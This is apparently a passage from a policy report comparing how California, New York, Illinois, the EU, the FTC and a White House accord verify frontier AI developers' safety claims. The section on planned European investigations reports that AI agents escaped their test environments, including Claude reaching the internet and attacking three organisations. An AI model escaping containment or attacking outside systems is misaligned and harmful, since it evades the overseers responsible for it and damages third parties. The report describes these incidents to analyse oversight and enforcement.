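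The European Union asks developers for a fuller document, but most of it goes to officials rather than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

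Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory to the Code gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what the Code involves for an imaginary developer. The developer always examines four risks: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. In its model report, the developer describes how it assessed and reduced each risk, and it updates the report when something important changes. For its most capable models, it repeats the full assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions.

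The public may see only a summary of the EU model report, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An outside researcher may therefore learn more from a Californian system card. EU officials, however, can examine reasoning that neither the researcher nor Californian officials receive.

### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. There is an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It would probably cover a company that published a wrong score because of an obscure software fault, but probably not if the company repeated the score after its engineers had reported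 the fault.

Selective wording is harder to judge. Anthropic's public statement that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but left out how close the private estimate was to 2. A prosecutor would have to argue that the omission misled readers about catastrophic risk in a way that mattered.

Only California's attorney general can sue under these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines for several violations could add up, and a proven lie would also hurt a company's standing with customers and investors, but the fines alone are unlikely to deter a large developer.

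The attorney general also needs a way to find out that a statement is false. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. It doesn't protect most other employees, although California's general whistleblower law may. The attorney general can also subpoena records during an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one.

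American consumer-protection law covers a much wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, and since a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer it has required advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for factual claims before they make them. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate support when it advertised, without proving that the claim was false.

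The support an advertiser needs for a claim depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that claims to have a particular level of proof must have at least that much. If a developer advertised that "independent tests show our model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests", it would need independent tests with that result.

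In April 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate and told customers it had used a wide range of material to develop it, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. Independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

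Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final that August. The company may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on compliance. The settlement included no fine, but breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation.

Workado's mistake is common in safety reports. A figure for one kind of input may be accurate, but customers will assume it applies to everything they use the product for. The FTC could pursue Workado easily because "98 percent" was a precise claim that testing could disprove. A promise that a tool was "designed to be reliable" would have been much harder to challenge. A rule against unsupported claims can therefore encourage companies to make vaguer ones.

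The FTC can also act against broken promises. If a hosting company advertised zero data retention and stored its customers' prompts anyway, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive even though no AI law mentions such a claim.

European law protects the regulator from false information more directly than it protects the public. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. For the public, national consumer laws cover misleading advertising.

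### Powers to inspect and test

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A July 2025 version of the bill included third-party assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law omits them. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to examine the underlying records or test a model.

California's legislature has since tried to create a supply of qualified inspectors. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported in early September that the legislature had passed SB 813, a bill that would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028.

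Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor will examine the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially" complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days the company must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

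Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The law firm warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to consider which parts of the process are legally privileged. If companies claimed privilege broadly, the state might never see the auditor's most useful working papers.

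The audit will be good at establishing whether a company followed its framework. It is less likely to show whether the framework was adequate, since the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the company's tests of its models. The law bars certain conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

The EU's Code of Practice brings in outsiders earlier. Signatories must normally test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The two main exceptions are when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, and when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators but could not find any. After release, signatories must also give evaluators access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with few safeguards, unless the first exception applies.

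The developer initially judges whether a model is similarly safe, so an overconfident company could skip the check that would have revealed its mistake. The company has to justify the decision to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules itself. It can:

1. demand documents and information from the developer;
2. evaluate the model, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, with access that may extend to source code;
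3. require the developer to fix a problem, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine of 3 percent would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to its model as well as for breaking the safety rules, so a developer can't avoid an evaluation just by refusing. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the technical work.

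### The planned European investigations

The first serious use of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, which Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

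The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

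The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act, which exempts research, applies to the two incidents. Both happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that the law covered them. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's guidelines support the argument that a developer can't postpone its duties until a model goes on sale. METR's example framework quotes them as saying that a model's life cycle begins with its main training run and that developers must assess systemic risk continuously throughout that cycle. The companies could reply that guidelines cannot extend a law beyond its text, and that the text doesn't cover a test model they never sold. Which reading prevails will determine whether European inspectors can examine the period when developers do much of their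 most dangerous testing.

### The White House accord

The US has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (for its AI business, xAI) signed an agreement with President Trump after a White House meeting. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give safety staff enough authority to stop models hacking other systems, use independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

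The companies have since agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists as follows:

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider see whether the company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor announces it |
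| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | No, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and fail |

The deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September, but a company could meet all of them without producing any evidence about its models. The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits, and none of the listed commitments requires a company to publish the findings. The accord also doesn't define "independent auditor", an omission that Desai criticised.

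A public promise can still have legal consequences. The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that told customers an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when no audit had taken place, but it is less clear that it would. When asked how the government would deal with misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

### Disclosure or inspection

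*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2024 law that named a particular biology test, for example, might now require developers to run a test that every leading model passes. Supporters of disclosure-based rules also argue that they let companies, whose staff know the models best, choose their own methods, and let outsiders compare the results. Under such rules, the government also doesn't have to hold model weights or trade secrets that thieves would like to steal.

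*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws. Lawmakers find it easier to agree that companies should explain their precautions than on what those precautions should be.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks can encourage them to write undemanding ones. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes this objection to New York's law, and it applies equally to California's. Suppose one developer promises to run five tests before every release and misses one. It has broken the law, while a rival that promises to run "such tests as it considers appropriate" could run two and comply. Public criticism might push the rival to promise more, but the threat of a penalty discourages it from doing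 so.

Supporters of inspection also doubt that companies will report their own failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the law may be enforced only in egregious cases. It quotes the expert report on which California based the law. That report said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence about smoking. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports support a milder version of this point, because they found mistakes that readers of the public versions could not have noticed.

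That expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, gives the fullest account of how this should work. Under this approach, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what the companies say. The resulting evidence helps lawmakers decide whether stricter rules are needed. Singer and colleagues think this avoids a choice between acting too early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm.

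SB 53 does much more for the trust part of this approach than for the verification part. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They had useful experience of the subject, but some have a stake in it. One of the writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that administers SB 53, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

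Inspection requires money and skilled staff. The Next Web reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A regulator could hardly accept free credits from a company it was investigating. It would also need to recruit from the small group of people who can do such work.

More access can't settle every claim either. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying a law and making a claim verifiable. A company can supply every document a law requires even when no one can check the underlying claim, such as that its model has no hidden objective. An official who certified such a claim after an inspection might give the public false confidence.

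Inspection is therefore most valuable for claims that can be checked against records, such as when a test finished, which version it covered and who approved the release. Inspectors don't have to check every release. If they check 3 of a company's 10 releases each year, chosen at random, and the company breaks its promise on one of the 10, it has a 30 percent chance of being caught. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine is at most $300,000. With a maximum penalty of 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover, the expected fine could be as much as $180 million. California would need higher penalties as well as inspectors to give a large developer a strong financial reason to comply.

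### One claim under each regime

Suppose OpenAI said it had kept its promise to test a new model before deployment, but a reader suspected that one test finished after the release. Dated test logs and the release record would settle the question.

| Regime | Who could demand the logs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | The attorney general, during an investigation | Somebody has to give the attorney general a reason to investigate |
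| New York, from January 2027 | State officials enforcing the RAISE Act | No routine audit |
| Illinois, from January 2028 | The company's auditor, every year, and the attorney general during an investigation | The company hires the auditor, and the public sees a redacted report |
| European Union, since August 2026 | The Commission | The company may dispute that the law covers its internal research |
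| White House accord | The company's auditor, if the company agrees | No penalty for refusing |
| Federal consumer law | The FTC, during an investigation | The claim must be likely to influence customers |

If the logs showed that the test was late, California could penalise OpenAI for breaking its framework and for saying it had complied. The good-faith exception might excuse the statement but not the late test. The Commission could run the test itself, which would show whether the delay had concealed a dangerous ability.

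None of these regimes lets an ordinary reader demand the logs, but someone who sues the company can ask a court to order it to hand over relevant records. Duball describes a class action filed in San Francisco against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit could bring out internal documents that no disclosure law requires the company to publish.
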